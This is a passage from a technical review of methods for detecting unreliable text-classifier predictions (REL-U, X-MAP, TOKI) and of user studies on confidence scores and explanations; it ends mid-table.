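$$s = \sum_i\sum_j d_{ij}\,p_i\,p_j, \qquad d_{ii}=0$$

where $d_{ij}$ is a learned, non-negative number for each pair of classes. Setting every $d_{ij}$ between different classes to 1 gives the Gini score that DOCTOR uses, $1-\sum_i p_i^2$. With two classes and a softmax confidence of $p$, the two scores become

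$$s_{\text{REL-U}} = 2d_{12}\,p(1-p), \qquad s_{\text{Gini}} = 2p(1-p)$$

Both fall steadily as $p$ rises from 0.5 to 1, and so does entropy. The table uses $d_{12} = 0.5$.

| Softmax confidence | Entropy (bits) | Gini score | REL-U score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.095 | 0.048 |

All the columns rank the three messages in the same order, so they have the same AUROC. ODIN can produce a slightly different ranking because it perturbs the input before calculating the score.

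Learning $d_{12}$ can't improve the ranking. When right and wrong predictions are weighted equally, the formula sets $d_{12}$ to zero if the wrong ones have a lower average $p(1-p)$ than the right ones. Every message then gets a score of zero, and the ranking is lost.

With three classes, REL-U can learn which pairs a classifier confuses most. Suppose a classifier often confuses complaints with questions but seldom with praise, so $d$ is 1 for the first pair and 0.1 for the second. One message has probabilities of 0.6 for complaint and 0.4 for question, and another has 0.6 for complaint and 0.4 for praise. Softmax confidence and the Gini score are the same for both messages, while REL-U gives 0.48 to the first and 0.048 to the second. Dadalto and colleagues tested REL-U on images with 10 or 100 classes, where it performed best in 11 of 20 experiments. A spam filter with two labels has only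 one pair to confuse, so comparing X-MAP with these baselines is close to comparing it with just one.

### Re-accepting messages that confidence rejected

Zhang and colleagues also used X-MAP as a "repair layer". An output-based detector first rejects the messages it scores as doubtful. X-MAP then checks only those messages and re-accepts any whose attributions fit the profile. This can recover correct predictions, but it can also re-accept errors that the first detector had caught.

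The table shows the results with the original topic profiles. The totals before the repair follow from the published counts and percentages, and the last row assumes that the first detector caught 95% of all errors.

| | Logistic regression | SVM | Naïve Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions rejected at first | 957 | 3,055 | 3,204 |
| Of these, re-accepted | 903 (94%) | 2,631 (86%) | 3,038 (95%) |
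| Errors caught at first | 506 | 188 | 281 |
| Of these, re-accepted | 78 (15%) | 100 (53%) | 214 (76%) |
| Share of all errors still caught | 80% | 44% | 23% |

The repair works well for logistic regression. Errors made up 35% of the messages rejected at first and 89% of those still rejected after the repair, so a person checking them would waste far less time. With Naïve Bayes, the share of errors among rejected messages also rises, from 8% to 29%, but the system now misses more than three quarters of all errors.

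Zhang and colleagues summarise each result by subtracting the re-accepted errors from the re-accepted correct predictions. By this count, Naïve Bayes has the largest net gain, 2,824 messages, and logistic regression the smallest, 825. The subtraction gives an accepted error the same weight as an unnecessary rejection, which is a poor assumption for phishing.

With the earlier costs of 10 for an error and 1 for an abstention, each rescued correct prediction lowers the total cost by 1 and each re-accepted error raises it by 9. The repair therefore lowers the total cost by $903 - 9 \times 78 = 201$ for logistic regression, 1,731 for the SVM and 1,112 for Naïve Bayes. It raises the total cost once an error costs more than about 13 times as much as an abstention for logistic regression, 27 times for the SVM and 15 times for Naïve Bayes. A missed phishing message could easily exceed these ratios.

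According to the abstract, the repair layer recovers up to 97% of falsely rejected correct predictions with moderate leakage (re-accepted errors). Recovery at that level came from Naïve Bayes with modified topic profiles, and the same settings re-accepted between 51% and 68% of the errors already caught.

These modified profiles are named after uncertainty measures, and their results vary greatly between classifiers. With the SVM, the REL-U version rescued 87% of the correct predictions and re-accepted only 21% of the errors, much better than the original profile. With logistic regression, it rescued only 19% of the correct predictions. With Naïve Bayes, it re-accepted 38% of the errors but only 13% of the correct predictions, which is worse than choosing messages at random. A developer would need one set of labelled messages to choose a version and another to test the choice.

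### Would a looser threshold do as well?

Lowering the confidence threshold also re-accepts messages, and it doesn't require SHAP or topics. The repair layer is therefore worth adding only if it rejects fewer correct predictions than a looser threshold that catches the same share of errors. With repair, 54 correct predictions are still rejected for logistic regression, with 80% of errors caught. The SVM has 424 still rejected with 44% caught, and Naïve Bayes has 166 with 23% caught. The published repair results include recovery, leakage and net counts, but no comparison with a looser threshold.

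A rough calculation suggests when a looser threshold would be enough. Assume that the confidence scores of right and wrong predictions, on a suitable scale, follow two normal distributions with the same spread. The distance between the distributions determines both the AUROC and the number of correct predictions rejected at each threshold. We can then find the AUROC at which a looser threshold exactly matches the repair layer:

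| | Errors still caught | AUROC at which a looser threshold does as well |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 80% | over 0.999 |
| SVM | 44% | about 0.80 |
| Naïve Bayes | 23% | about 0.77 |

No ordinary confidence score would match the repair layer for logistic regression. To do so, it would have to catch 95% of the errors while rejecting fewer than two in every 1,000 correct predictions. At that rate, 957 false rejections would require a test set of more than 600,000 messages. The attribution profiles very probably added information in this case.

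For the other two classifiers, a fairly ordinary confidence score could do as well. Hendrycks and Gimpel's 2016 baseline had an AUROC above 0.80 on all six of its text datasets. The SVM and Naïve Bayes scores may have been worse, and real scores need not follow normal distributions. But the large numbers of rescued messages aren't evidence of a gain by themselves, because any threshold that misses half the errors will rescue many correct predictions.

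As further evidence that X-MAP adds information, Zhang and colleagues report that its AUROC stayed close to the value for the full test set on messages that an output-based detector had rejected, rightly or wrongly. This is encouraging because confidence handles these messages worst. However, the false-rejection rate at 95% of errors caught was unstable on these smaller sets and sometimes rose sharply. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat the results as evidence that the two signals complement each other, not as settings for a working filter.

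### Simple classifiers and changing spam

The experiments don't include a transformer such as BERT. With logistic regression, a word's weight is the same in every message, so its influence is easy to summarise in a profile. In a transformer, "free" might count towards spam in one sentence and have no effect in another, and SHAP's estimates are less stable. Correct predictions could then have more varied profiles, so an unusual profile would be a weaker sign of an error.

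The datasets are small, and Zhang and colleagues augmented them. If variants of one message appear in both the profile data and the test data, X-MAP may seem better at recognising correct predictions than it would be on new messages. One of the sources, the SMS Spam Collection, dates from 2011. Spammers change their wording to get past filters, so the divergence might rise for correct and wrong predictions alike, and a profile would need regular updates. A classifier that performs badly on one label may also leave too few reliable examples to build a profile for that label.

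A less ambitious use of attributions is to explain why another method flagged a prediction. In *Error Detection for Multimodal Classification*, Bonnier (2025) detects likely errors from a model's internal representations and from patterns of failure in validation data, then uses Shapley values to show which features led to each flag. In this design, a poor attribution can mislead someone reading the explanation but can't cause the detector to miss an error.

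### Explanation size on images

The size of an explanation can also indicate an error, at least for small image classifiers. In *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2024) calculated explanations as sets of pixels that, if left unchanged, provably keep the prediction the same as long as the other pixels change only slightly. On handwritten digits, these sets averaged 177 of the 784 pixels for correct predictions and 399 for wrong ones. Their size was competitive with softmax confidence at detecting errors on digits and traffic signs. The networks were tiny, and even a fast version of the search took about 28 seconds per digit on a network with two hidden layers of ten units.

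The difference was much smaller in larger models. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, tested 15 classifiers on photographs from ImageNet. They looked for the smallest set of pixels that reproduced the original label when a constant value replaced all the others. This is a weaker requirement than the formal guarantee. The sets for wrong predictions were larger by only 2.6% of the image's area on average. Some of the largest models needed about 5% of the image whether their predictions were right or wrong, much like the text classifiers that kept their predictions after most of the words were removed.

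## An automatic check of the words behind correct predictions

X-MAP uses attributions to find wrong labels. Attributions might also help find correct labels that a classifier reached for poor reasons, like the posts it assigned to atheism because of the word "Posting". People can find such labels by reading explanations one at a time, but this is slow. When Ledel and Herbold (2022), in *Studying the explanations for the automated prediction of bug and non-bug issues*, planned to rate the explanations of 3,092 predictions, they estimated that each rater would need 258 to 515 hours.

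Lam, Cho and colleagues (2024) proposed an automatic replacement called TOKI in *Automated Trustworthiness Oracle Generation for Machine Learning Text Classifiers*. TOKI checks whether the words that contributed most to a prediction are related in meaning to the predicted class. They report that it matches human judgements better than a rule based on confidence does.

### How TOKI judges a prediction

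TOKI relies on word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words. Words that occur in similar contexts have similar embeddings. The usual measure of closeness between two embeddings $u$ and $v$ is the cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two word vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. "Rude" should have a high similarity to "impolite" and a low one to "Tuesday".

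The first three steps prepare the check, and the fourth applies it to a new prediction:

1. TOKI takes the training texts that the classifier labels correctly and uses an explanation method such as LIME to collect the words that drove those predictions.
2. It clusters the embeddings of these words, so that words with similar meanings end up together.
3. It keeps the clusters that are related to the name of the class. Their words become the keywords for that class.
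4. It compares the most influential words in the new prediction with the keywords of the predicted class, and accepts the prediction if the related words outweigh the unrelated ones.

The first step doesn't exclude shortcuts, because they also lead to correct predictions on the training texts. For example, that step would collect "posting" among the words for atheism, and the comparison with the class name in the third step would have to remove it.

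Suppose a classifier labels restaurant reviews as positive or negative, and many negative training reviews mention Tuesday, the regular chef's day off. The words collected for the negative class might form three clusters: "rude", "stale", "cold" and "awful"; "Tuesday" and "Monday"; and "waiter", "bread" and "menu". Only the first cluster is related to "negative", so only its words become keywords.

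Two classifiers now read the review "Cold soup, stale bread and a rude waiter last Tuesday". Both correctly label it negative with a confidence of 0.96, but their attributions differ:

| Word | Related to "negative"? | First classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| rude | yes | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| stale | yes | 0.21 | 0 |
| cold | yes | 0.14 | 0 |
| Tuesday | no | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| waiter | no | 0.04 | 0.16 |
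| bread | no | 0 | 0.09 |
| Total, related words | | 0.63 | 0.08 |
| Total, unrelated words | | 0.14 | 0.60 |

TOKI accepts the first prediction and rejects the second, while any confidence threshold would accept both or reject both. The second classifier will probably perform poorly for a restaurant whose chef doesn't work on Sundays.

TOWER, an earlier system from some of the same researchers, also assumed that a trustworthy prediction rests on words related to its class. The researchers chose its settings using classifiers they had deliberately trained on noisy data. TOWER could detect that classifiers became less trustworthy as the noise increased, but it didn't work well on predictions that people had labelled as trustworthy or not. TOKI's clusters address one likely weakness of comparing words directly with a class. The word "stale" may not be very similar to "negative", but it belongs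 in a cluster with "awful", which is.

### What relatedness can miss

A word can be evidence for a class without being related to the class name. In the deceptive hotel reviews that Chen and colleagues discuss, "Chicago" was a useful clue, though its meaning is unrelated to deception. TOKI would probably reject a correct prediction based on it. A check based on embeddings may also accept a word that is evidence against the class, because antonyms often occur in similar contexts and so can have similar embeddings. If a classifier labels a review negative because of "delicious", the check may accept the word as an opinion about food even though it suggests a positive review.

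Some classes also have no characteristic words. Ledel and Herbold studied a classifier that separates reports of software bugs from other issues, such as feature requests or questions about licences. They expected it to detect signs of a bug, such as crashes and error messages, and to predict "non-bug" when it found none. In that case, there would be no signal for an explanation of a "non-bug" prediction to show. The same could apply to "legitimate" email or "normal" social-media posts, where it's hard to say which words a check should look for.

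The preparation can also take a lot of computation. With LIME's default of 5,000 altered texts, explaining 10,000 training texts takes 50 million runs of the classifier. Deleting one word at a time takes far fewer runs, one per word, but misses words that matter only together.

### Five sources of trust labels

Lam and colleagues tested TOKI on correct predictions from five datasets. They created one themselves and derived the rest from earlier research. The people in those studies had done quite different things, so "trustworthy" has several meanings in the benchmark.

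The labels for the Issues dataset are based on ratings of explanations. Ledel and Herbold planned for three raters to see LIME and SHAP explanations side by side and score each one +1, 0 or −1 on four criteria. Two of the criteria nearly measure whether the prediction has sound reasons. An explanation is "related" if its important words have a clear connection to the prediction, and "unambiguous" if it contains no words of mixed meaning. The other two criteria are whether the words fit together and whether the explanation offers any insight into the model. Raters would judge only the explanation, without seeing the true label.

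In a second study, *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, Nguyen (2018) showed crowd workers a film review or newsgroup post with 10 or 20 words highlighted and asked them to guess what label a small neural network had given it. Five workers judged each version. The highlighted words were chosen by LIME, by deleting single words (omission), by gradients, or at random. The table shows how often workers guessed the network's label with ten words highlighted when that label was correct.

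| Texts | Random words | LIME, 5,000 samples | Omission | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 65% | 90% | 93% | 94% |
| Negative film reviews | 48% | 90% | 92% | 87% |
| Atheism posts | 66% | 74% | 65% | 71% |
| Christianity posts | 66% | 83% | 80% | 83% |

On film reviews, the explanations clearly helped. On atheism posts, the words found by omission were no more useful than random ones. One reason may be that the network relied on words that meant nothing to the workers, as Nguyen notes that the newsgroup network picks up spurious features. If so, a failed guess is a fair sign that the network's reasons were unsound. A successful guess is weaker evidence that they were sound, because workers could also read the text and assume that the network had got it right. In another experiment on film reviews, Nguyen replaced eight of the ten highlighted words with random ones,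 and workers still guessed 74% of the correct "positive" predictions.

Nguyen considers the network's wrong predictions the most revealing about an explanation, because workers can guess those only if the explanation persuades them that the network made a mistake. Lam and colleagues' benchmark keeps only correct predictions, so it leaves out these cases.

For the last two sources, the trust label depends on overlap between the words in an explanation and the words that people marked. *CAMS* (Garg, Saxena and colleagues, 2022) combines 3,155 newly collected Reddit posts about mental health with 1,896 from an existing dataset. For each post, annotators categorized the cause of the person's difficulties and marked the phrases that pointed to it. *HateXplain* (2020) provides social-media posts in which annotators highlighted the words that supported their label.

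Marked words are an uncertain standard because annotators disagree about which words to mark. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) reports how well the three annotators of each HateXplain post agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. They scored 0.42 for the labels (normal, offensive or hate speech) and 0.49 for the marked words. Agreement was higher in a similar Portuguese dataset, where two experts chose between only two labels, at 0.75 for the labels and 0.62 for the words. When agreement is as low as in HateXplain, whether a prediction counts as trustworthy could depend on which annotator's marks are used.

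### Labels that depend on the explanation

The overlap labels favour any method that uses explanations. Suppose a classifier correctly identifies unemployment as the cause in a post, with a confidence of 0.97, because the writer mentions losing a job, but LIME explains the prediction poorly, listing "since", "really" and "March". None of these words overlap with the phrase the annotator marked, so the benchmark labels the prediction untrustworthy. TOKI checks the same list, finds nothing related to the class and rejects the prediction, which counts as a success. The confidence rule accepts the prediction, which counts as an error even though the classifier based it on the mention of losing a job.

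An unfaithful explanation therefore affects both TOKI's decision and the label that decision has to match. It affects them in the same direction, so the error never shows up in the score. Lam and colleagues' results show signs of this. They ran the tests with explanations from LIME, omission and gradients, and the published figures imply different shares of trustworthy predictions for the three methods on the same data. If the labels described only the classifier's reasons, the share would not change with the explanation method.

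The ratings in Issues and the guesses in Nguyen's data also concern a particular explanation, but a person judged it without first marking words. TOKI's success on those labels would at least show that embeddings can be used to imitate a human reader's judgments, which is useful in itself if the alternative is several hundred hours of reading.

### The comparison with confidence

The comparison rule accepts predictions with a classifier confidence of at least 0.9 and rejects the rest. This is a strange test of a confidence score, because such scores are mainly meant to separate correct predictions from wrong ones, and the benchmark contains only correct predictions.

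Suppose a classifier makes 1,000 predictions, of which 150 are wrong. A confidence threshold of 0.9 rejects 110 of the wrong ones and 100 of the right ones. This helps a user who wants to avoid errors, because it lowers the error rate among accepted predictions from 15% to about 5%. But the benchmark removes all 150 wrong predictions before testing. Of the predictions the threshold rejected, only the 100 correct ones remain, and if most of those were made for sound reasons, most of the rejections will count against it.

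Lam and colleagues also found that between 51% and 92% of low-confidence predictions were trustworthy, depending on the dataset. This doesn't show that the confidence scores were wrong. A review that praises the food and complains about the service contains good evidence for both labels, so a confidence of 0.55 is appropriate even if the prediction is correct and rests entirely on relevant words.

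Confidence is somewhat related to these labels. In Nguyen's experiment, workers guessed more accurately when the network was more confident, with a rank correlation of 0.24 on the newsgroup posts. On film reviews, workers' accuracy was about 3.4 percentage points higher for each 0.1 increase in confidence, after Nguyen controlled for whether the prediction was right and how many words had to be removed to change it. A rule with a single threshold can't make full use of such a gradual relationship. An AUROC for the confidence score would have measured how well it ranks trustworthy predictions above untrustworthy ones across all thresholds.

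### Always answering "trustworthy"

The simplest possible rule accepts everything. It is the same as the confidence rule with its threshold lowered to zero, and its accuracy equals the share of predictions that people considered trustworthy. On two of the datasets that share is so high that TOKI can't beat it:

| | Lam and colleagues' own dataset | Issues | CAMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of always answering "trustworthy" | 92.2% | 98.0% | 62.0% |
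| Accuracy of TOKI | 92.2% | 95.8% | 87.8% |
| Share of TOKI's rejections that were justified | about 50% | at most 32% | at least 76% |

The last row follows from the first two. On the researchers' own dataset, TOKI made as many mistakes as the rule that accepts everything, so it must have wrongly rejected one trustworthy prediction for each untrustworthy one it caught. On Issues, only 2.0% of the predictions were untrustworthy. Even if TOKI caught all of them, its 4.2% error rate means that it wrongly rejected more than twice as many trustworthy predictions.

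TOKI's rejections may still be useful to someone who checks them by hand. Only 7.8% of the predictions in the researchers' own dataset were untrustworthy, so a list on which half are untrustworthy saves a lot of reading. But letting TOKI discard those predictions automatically would be unwise.

On CAMS the result is very different. TOKI misjudged 12.2% of the predictions, compared with 38.0% for accepting everything. Even if every error was an untrustworthy prediction that it accepted, TOKI still caught 68% of the untrustworthy ones. By the same reasoning, it accepted at least 80% of the trustworthy ones. This is a strong result, although CAMS is one of the two datasets in which the label depends on overlap with the explanation.

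The high share of trustworthy labels in Issues is surprising. Only 36% of the issues in the collection that Ledel and Herbold sampled from were bugs. If most of the benchmark's predictions were also "non-bug", and those predictions had no signal to explain, raters should have been dissatisfied much more than 2% of the time. Either the classifier used recognisable signs of a non-bug, such as the wording of a feature request, or the standard for "trustworthy" was lenient.

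### Specificity and the G-mean

Accuracy says little when nearly all the labels are the same. Specificity, the share of untrustworthy predictions that a rule rejects, is more useful here. Sensitivity is the share of trustworthy predictions it accepts, and the G-mean combines the two:

$$G = \sqrt{\text{sensitivity}\times\text{specificity}}$$

Accepting everything gives a sensitivity of 1 but a specificity of 0, and therefore a G-mean of 0, so a rule can't get a good G-mean by ignoring the rare class. The accuracy figures imply that TOKI's G-mean on CAMS is between 0.82 and 0.90.

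The published G-mean of the confidence rule on Issues is 0.312, but Lam and colleagues' own formula gives 0.438. The corrected value is still poor, since a rule could reach it by accepting 96% of the trustworthy predictions and rejecting only 20% of the untrustworthy ones. But the published value understates how well the confidence rule did on the dataset where TOKI's accuracy was least impressive.

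A larger problem is the abstract's main claim that TOKI is 142% more accurate than the confidence rule, which would make its accuracy 2.42 times as high. Since accuracy can't exceed 100%, the confidence rule would have to be right less than 42% of the time. In the detailed results, TOKI's accuracy is about 1% to 46% higher, depending on the dataset. The 142% may refer to some other measure, but these results don't support it as a gain in accuracy.

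### Confident predictions based on unrelated words

Depending on the dataset, between 2% and 29% of correct predictions with a confidence of at least 0.8 were untrustworthy, meaning that they rested on words people didn't consider good reasons. This finding doesn't depend on the choice of rival rule, and it is the most useful one for someone who relies on confidence, because a threshold of 0.8 would accept all of these untrustworthy predictions.

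In some of these cases, the explanation may be poor rather than the classifier's reasons, especially where the labels come from overlap. Editing the text, for instance by replacing "Tuesday" with "Thursday", can show whether the problem is the explanation or the reasons. TOKI makes this check practical by reducing the number of predictions that need it.

Since the two rules detect different faults, using them together would make more sense than choosing one. A confidence threshold can reject predictions that are likely to be wrong, and TOKI can then check the confident ones that remain. TOKI can't replace the threshold, because a wrong prediction may be based on a word related to the predicted class. For example, TOKI would probably accept a "positive" label for "Wonderful, it broke on the first day", since "wonderful" is closely related to that class.

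This kind of check might also catch some confident errors, although the benchmark can't measure how many. In one of Nguyen's examples, the network confidently assigned an email from the atheism newsgroup to Christianity. It relied on words including "thank", "mail", "seminary", "before", "question" and "during", of which only "seminary" has an obvious connection with religion. In another case, the network wrongly labelled a film review positive because of words such as "hair", "runs", "Quentin" and "Clint". It had learned to associate the two names with praise. It would be reasonable for TOKI to reject both predictions.

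## What people gain from seeing confidence, explanations or both

The people who supplied TOKI's trust labels judged predictions without having to act on them. In practice, many classifiers only advise. A person sees the predicted label, perhaps with a confidence score or an explanation, and makes the final decision. With two possible labels, the accuracy of those decisions is

$$A = a\,g_{\text{right}} + (1-a)\,(1-g_{\text{wrong}})$$

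where $a$ is the classifier's accuracy, $g_{\text{right}}$ is the share of its right labels that the person follows and $g_{\text{wrong}}$ is the share of its wrong labels that the person follows.

Suppose that, in a task with two classes, explanations raise the share of correct predictions people accept by 10 percentage points, and the share of wrong predictions they accept by the same amount. People's final accuracy then rises by 7.4 points if the classifier is 87% accurate, and not at all if it is 50% accurate. An experiment with a very accurate classifier can therefore make explanations look useful when they have only made people more likely to accept any prediction, right or wrong.

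*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists eight earlier experiments with explanations. In all seven that have comparable figures, the model did better alone than people did with its help. In one, people's accuracy at detecting deceptive reviews was 51.1% without help and 74.6% with it, but the model's own accuracy was 87.0%, so participants would have done better by copying every label.

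### Reviews and law-school questions

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose texts on which people and the model were about equally accurate. Two tasks were to label beer reviews and book reviews as positive or negative. A RoBERTa model was right on 84% of the 50 reviews in each set. The third task used 20 multiple-choice reasoning questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, and the model got 65% of them right. In pilot tests, people working alone were right on 87% of the beer reviews, 85% of the book reviews and 67% of the LSAT questions.

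For the main study they recruited 1,626 crowd workers, of whom about 100 completed each version of each task. The versions differed in what people saw:

- no help;
- the predicted label and its confidence;
- the label, its confidence and an explanation of that label;
- the same, plus an explanation of the next most probable label;
- an adaptive version, which explained the second label only when confidence was below a threshold.

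LIME selected the words to highlight in the reviews. Another adaptive version highlighted phrases that one of the researchers had picked. All the LSAT explanations were short arguments that the researchers wrote or condensed from a study guide. The researchers also recalibrated the model's confidence on the reviews, told participants after each answer whether it was right, and paid bonuses for accuracy.

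People who saw the model's label and confidence were right on 89% of the beer reviews, compared with 82% for people without help and 84% for the model alone. They also did better than both on the other tasks. No kind of explanation significantly improved on confidence alone. When people also saw an explanation of the predicted label, their accuracy on the beer reviews was 88%. Given the number of participants and the spread of their scores, a true gain of more than about one point on those reviews is unlikely. People were no more accurate with phrases chosen by a person than with LIME's, although they liked the person's phrases more. On the beer reviews, 70% of people found the assistance helpful when it included those phrases, compared with 57% when it showed confidence alone.

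A simple rule based on confidence could produce the beer result. The model was right on 24 of the 25 reviews where it was most confident and on 18 of the other 25. Someone who copied its labels on the confident half and was right 82% of the time on the rest would reach 89% overall. Some participants described a rule like this, with confidence thresholds averaging 83% on the beer reviews and 89% on the book reviews.

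The similar averages combine two opposite effects. Explaining the predicted label made people more accurate when the model was right, but on the beer reviews and LSAT questions it made them less accurate when the model was wrong. With a model that is 84% accurate, a one-point gain in people's accuracy where the model is right offsets a loss of about five points where it is wrong, so the average can stay the same even when people do much worse on the texts the model gets wrong.

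The exception was the book reviews, where people did about 5% better with an explanation than with confidence alone when the model was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of these errors were obvious to people, who then learned to rely less on the model. However, each set of reviews contained only eight errors, and the LSAT set contained seven, so even with a hundred people per condition, the study doesn't show whether the same would happen with other errors.

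Explanations of both labels made people follow the model less often when its confidence was low. This didn't significantly raise accuracy, probably in part because 18 of the 25 low-confidence labels were right, so rejecting more of them helps only if people can tell which seven are wrong.

No one in the study saw the predicted label without a confidence score, so the results can't show how much of the improvement over unaided people came from the score. They do show that the explanations added little or nothing to that improvement.

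### Better trust without better decisions

People can adjust their trust in a model sensibly without making better decisions. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 people to predict from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants first made their own prediction, then chose between it and the model's. Some saw a message saying how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people.

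With that message, participants chose the model's prediction more often when its confidence was above 80%. Without the message, they relied on the model about equally at every confidence level. Yet their final accuracy didn't improve. Participants were 65% accurate on their own and the model was 75% accurate, and the model was more accurate than they were at every confidence level. The best policy was therefore always to choose the model, and knowing when it was unsure couldn't improve on that.

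A second experiment, with nine people, replaced the confidence score with a bar chart of Shapley values for attributes such as age and occupation. Their trust didn't vary with the model's confidence, and their accuracy was no better than without the chart. The group is too small to rule out a modest benefit. The experiment also compares explanations with confidence scores, whereas Bansal and colleagues added explanations to confidence scores.

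In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) found the same gap between people's ability to judge an answer and their ability to improve on it. About 120 people read answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o and estimated the chance that each answer was right. They didn't see the model's confidence, which the researchers calculated from its output probabilities.

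| Model and questions | AUROC, people's estimates | AUROC, model's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.589 | 0.751 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.602 | 0.746 |
| GPT-4o, short answers | 0.592 | 0.781 |

People who read a full explanation were much worse at separating right from wrong answers than a number the model had already produced. In another experiment, with 179 people, longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling which were right. The average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a bare phrase such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]".

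Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's confidence, for instance "I am not sure" when its confidence was low. In these cases people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Most participants lacked the specialist knowledge to find a better answer, even when they had good reason to doubt the model's. When participants changed the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions.

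Both experiments required people to give a final answer. Better-calibrated trust might have been more useful if people could have passed doubtful cases to an expert, because they would only have needed to recognise a likely error.

### Faithful and random highlights

*How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert, 2019) varied whether the explanation was faithful, which none of these earlier comparisons did. It used three classifiers for offensive tweets, with accuracies of 97%, 76% and 3%. The least accurate had learned from reversed labels. Participants saw either no highlights or four highlighted words per tweet, chosen for their influence on the classifier or at random.

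As a check, the researchers gave each classifier only the highlighted words. It repeated its original prediction at least 97% of the time with the influential words and 72% to 77% of the time with the random ones.

Participants labelled 15 tweets on their own, then labelled the same tweets again with the classifier's help. The table includes the 286 people whose answers were valid. A harmful switch is a change from a correct label to the classifier's wrong one, and the table gives these switches as a share of the cases where one was possible.

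| Classifier accuracy | Measure | Influential words | Random words | No highlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | Trust score | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 97% | Harmful switches | 36% | 17% | 6% |
| 76% | Trust score | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 76% | Harmful switches | 12% | 13% | 11% |
| 3% | Trust score | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 3% | Harmful switches | 7% | 7% | 9% |

The classifier's accuracy affected reported trust more than the highlights did, and none of the highlights increased trust. But reported trust didn't always match behavior. With the 97% accurate classifier, people who saw no highlights reported the most trust but were the least likely to accept its wrong predictions. With faithful highlights, the rate at which people switched from a right answer to a wrong one rose from 6% to 36%, while the share of their own mistakes they corrected rose only from 26% to 32%.

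That result could easily be due to chance. Participants using the most accurate classifier each had only about one chance to make a harmful switch, and there were about 32 people per group, so the difference is roughly nine or ten people. With the 76% accurate classifier, which made three or four errors per participant, the highlights had almost no effect on harmful switches. Papenmeier and colleagues call the behavioural results ambiguous.

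The experiment doesn't support the idea that a faithful explanation protects people from a classifier's errors. The participants didn't see a confidence score, so we can't tell whether one would have prevented some of the switches.

### Evidence for and against an uncertain label

Explanations might be most useful when confidence is low and a person has to take over. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019) tested this in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*. They used a convolutional network to classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative, and scientific abstracts as computer science, mathematics or physics. They chose 100 texts from each dataset that the network had classified with confidence below 0.7, half of them incorrectly.

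Participants guessed the true class of each text without seeing the text. They saw the predicted class, the probabilities, and up to three pieces of evidence for that class and three against it. A correct guess earned 1 point if the participant was confident and 0.5 if they were unsure, and a wrong guess lost the same amount. Someone who always accepted the predicted class with equal confidence would average 0.

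In a separate test, participants saw only the evidence for predictions that the network had made with confidence above 0.9. They scored points for guessing the class it had predicted, even if that class was wrong. The results for five of the nine methods are below.

| Method | Convincing evidence, right predictions (reviews) | Convincing evidence, wrong predictions (reviews) | Uncertain reviews | Uncertain abstracts |
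|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random phrases | 0.13 | 0.12 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| LIME | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| Grad-CAM-Text | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Decision trees | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.10 | −0.11 |
| LRP, phrases | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.17 |

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the score for a class back through the network and divides it among the words. The version in the table, which adds up the values over phrases of two to four words, was the only method that did fairly well on both uncertain datasets. Decision trees that imitated the network's last layers scored highest on the reviews but did badly on the abstracts, perhaps because they gave people too few phrases to choose among three classes.

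Even the best score, 0.17, was small. If every guess had been confident, it would mean that 58.5% of them were right. On the reviews, random words scored 0.05, and the difference between them and decision trees wasn't statistically significant. People mostly accepted the predicted class whatever evidence they saw. With random words from the reviews, they averaged 0.53 when the network was right and −0.43 when it was wrong.

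LIME may not have helped because its words made the network's wrong predictions look almost as reasonable as its right ones (first two columns). Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni think LIME also found good evidence against the predicted class, which left people undecided. With LRP, the evidence for wrong predictions was usually unconvincing, so people paid more attention to the evidence for other classes. For one abstract, the network gave physics a probability of 0.48 and computer science only 0.07. But LRP's evidence for physics included the phrase "derive policy gradients", and a participant confidently and correctly chose computer science.

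Phrases also preserve context that single words lose. LIME's evidence against one positive prediction was "not", "else" and "someone", and a reader can learn little about a review from those words. In normal use, however, the reader would have the whole text, so phrases might help less.

In another test, explanations did little to help participants identify the worse of two networks. Participants compared the evidence that a good and a poor network had used for the same prediction, then chose the network that seemed more reasonable. On the reviews, no explanation method did significantly better than random words. On the abstracts, phrases from LRP did best, with an average score of 0.12.

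### Evidence that people can check

People detected errors better when the explanation contained facts relevant to the answer. In *Do Explanations Help Users Detect Errors in Open-Domain QA?*, González, Bansal and colleagues (2021) tested a system that answers questions from Wikipedia. Crowd workers accepted or rejected its answers, half of which were wrong. The explanations were passages that contained the answer, and people who saw or heard them also received the confidence score. A group of 75 people tested each version.

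| What people received | Correct decisions, spoken | Correct decisions, on screen |
|---|---|---|
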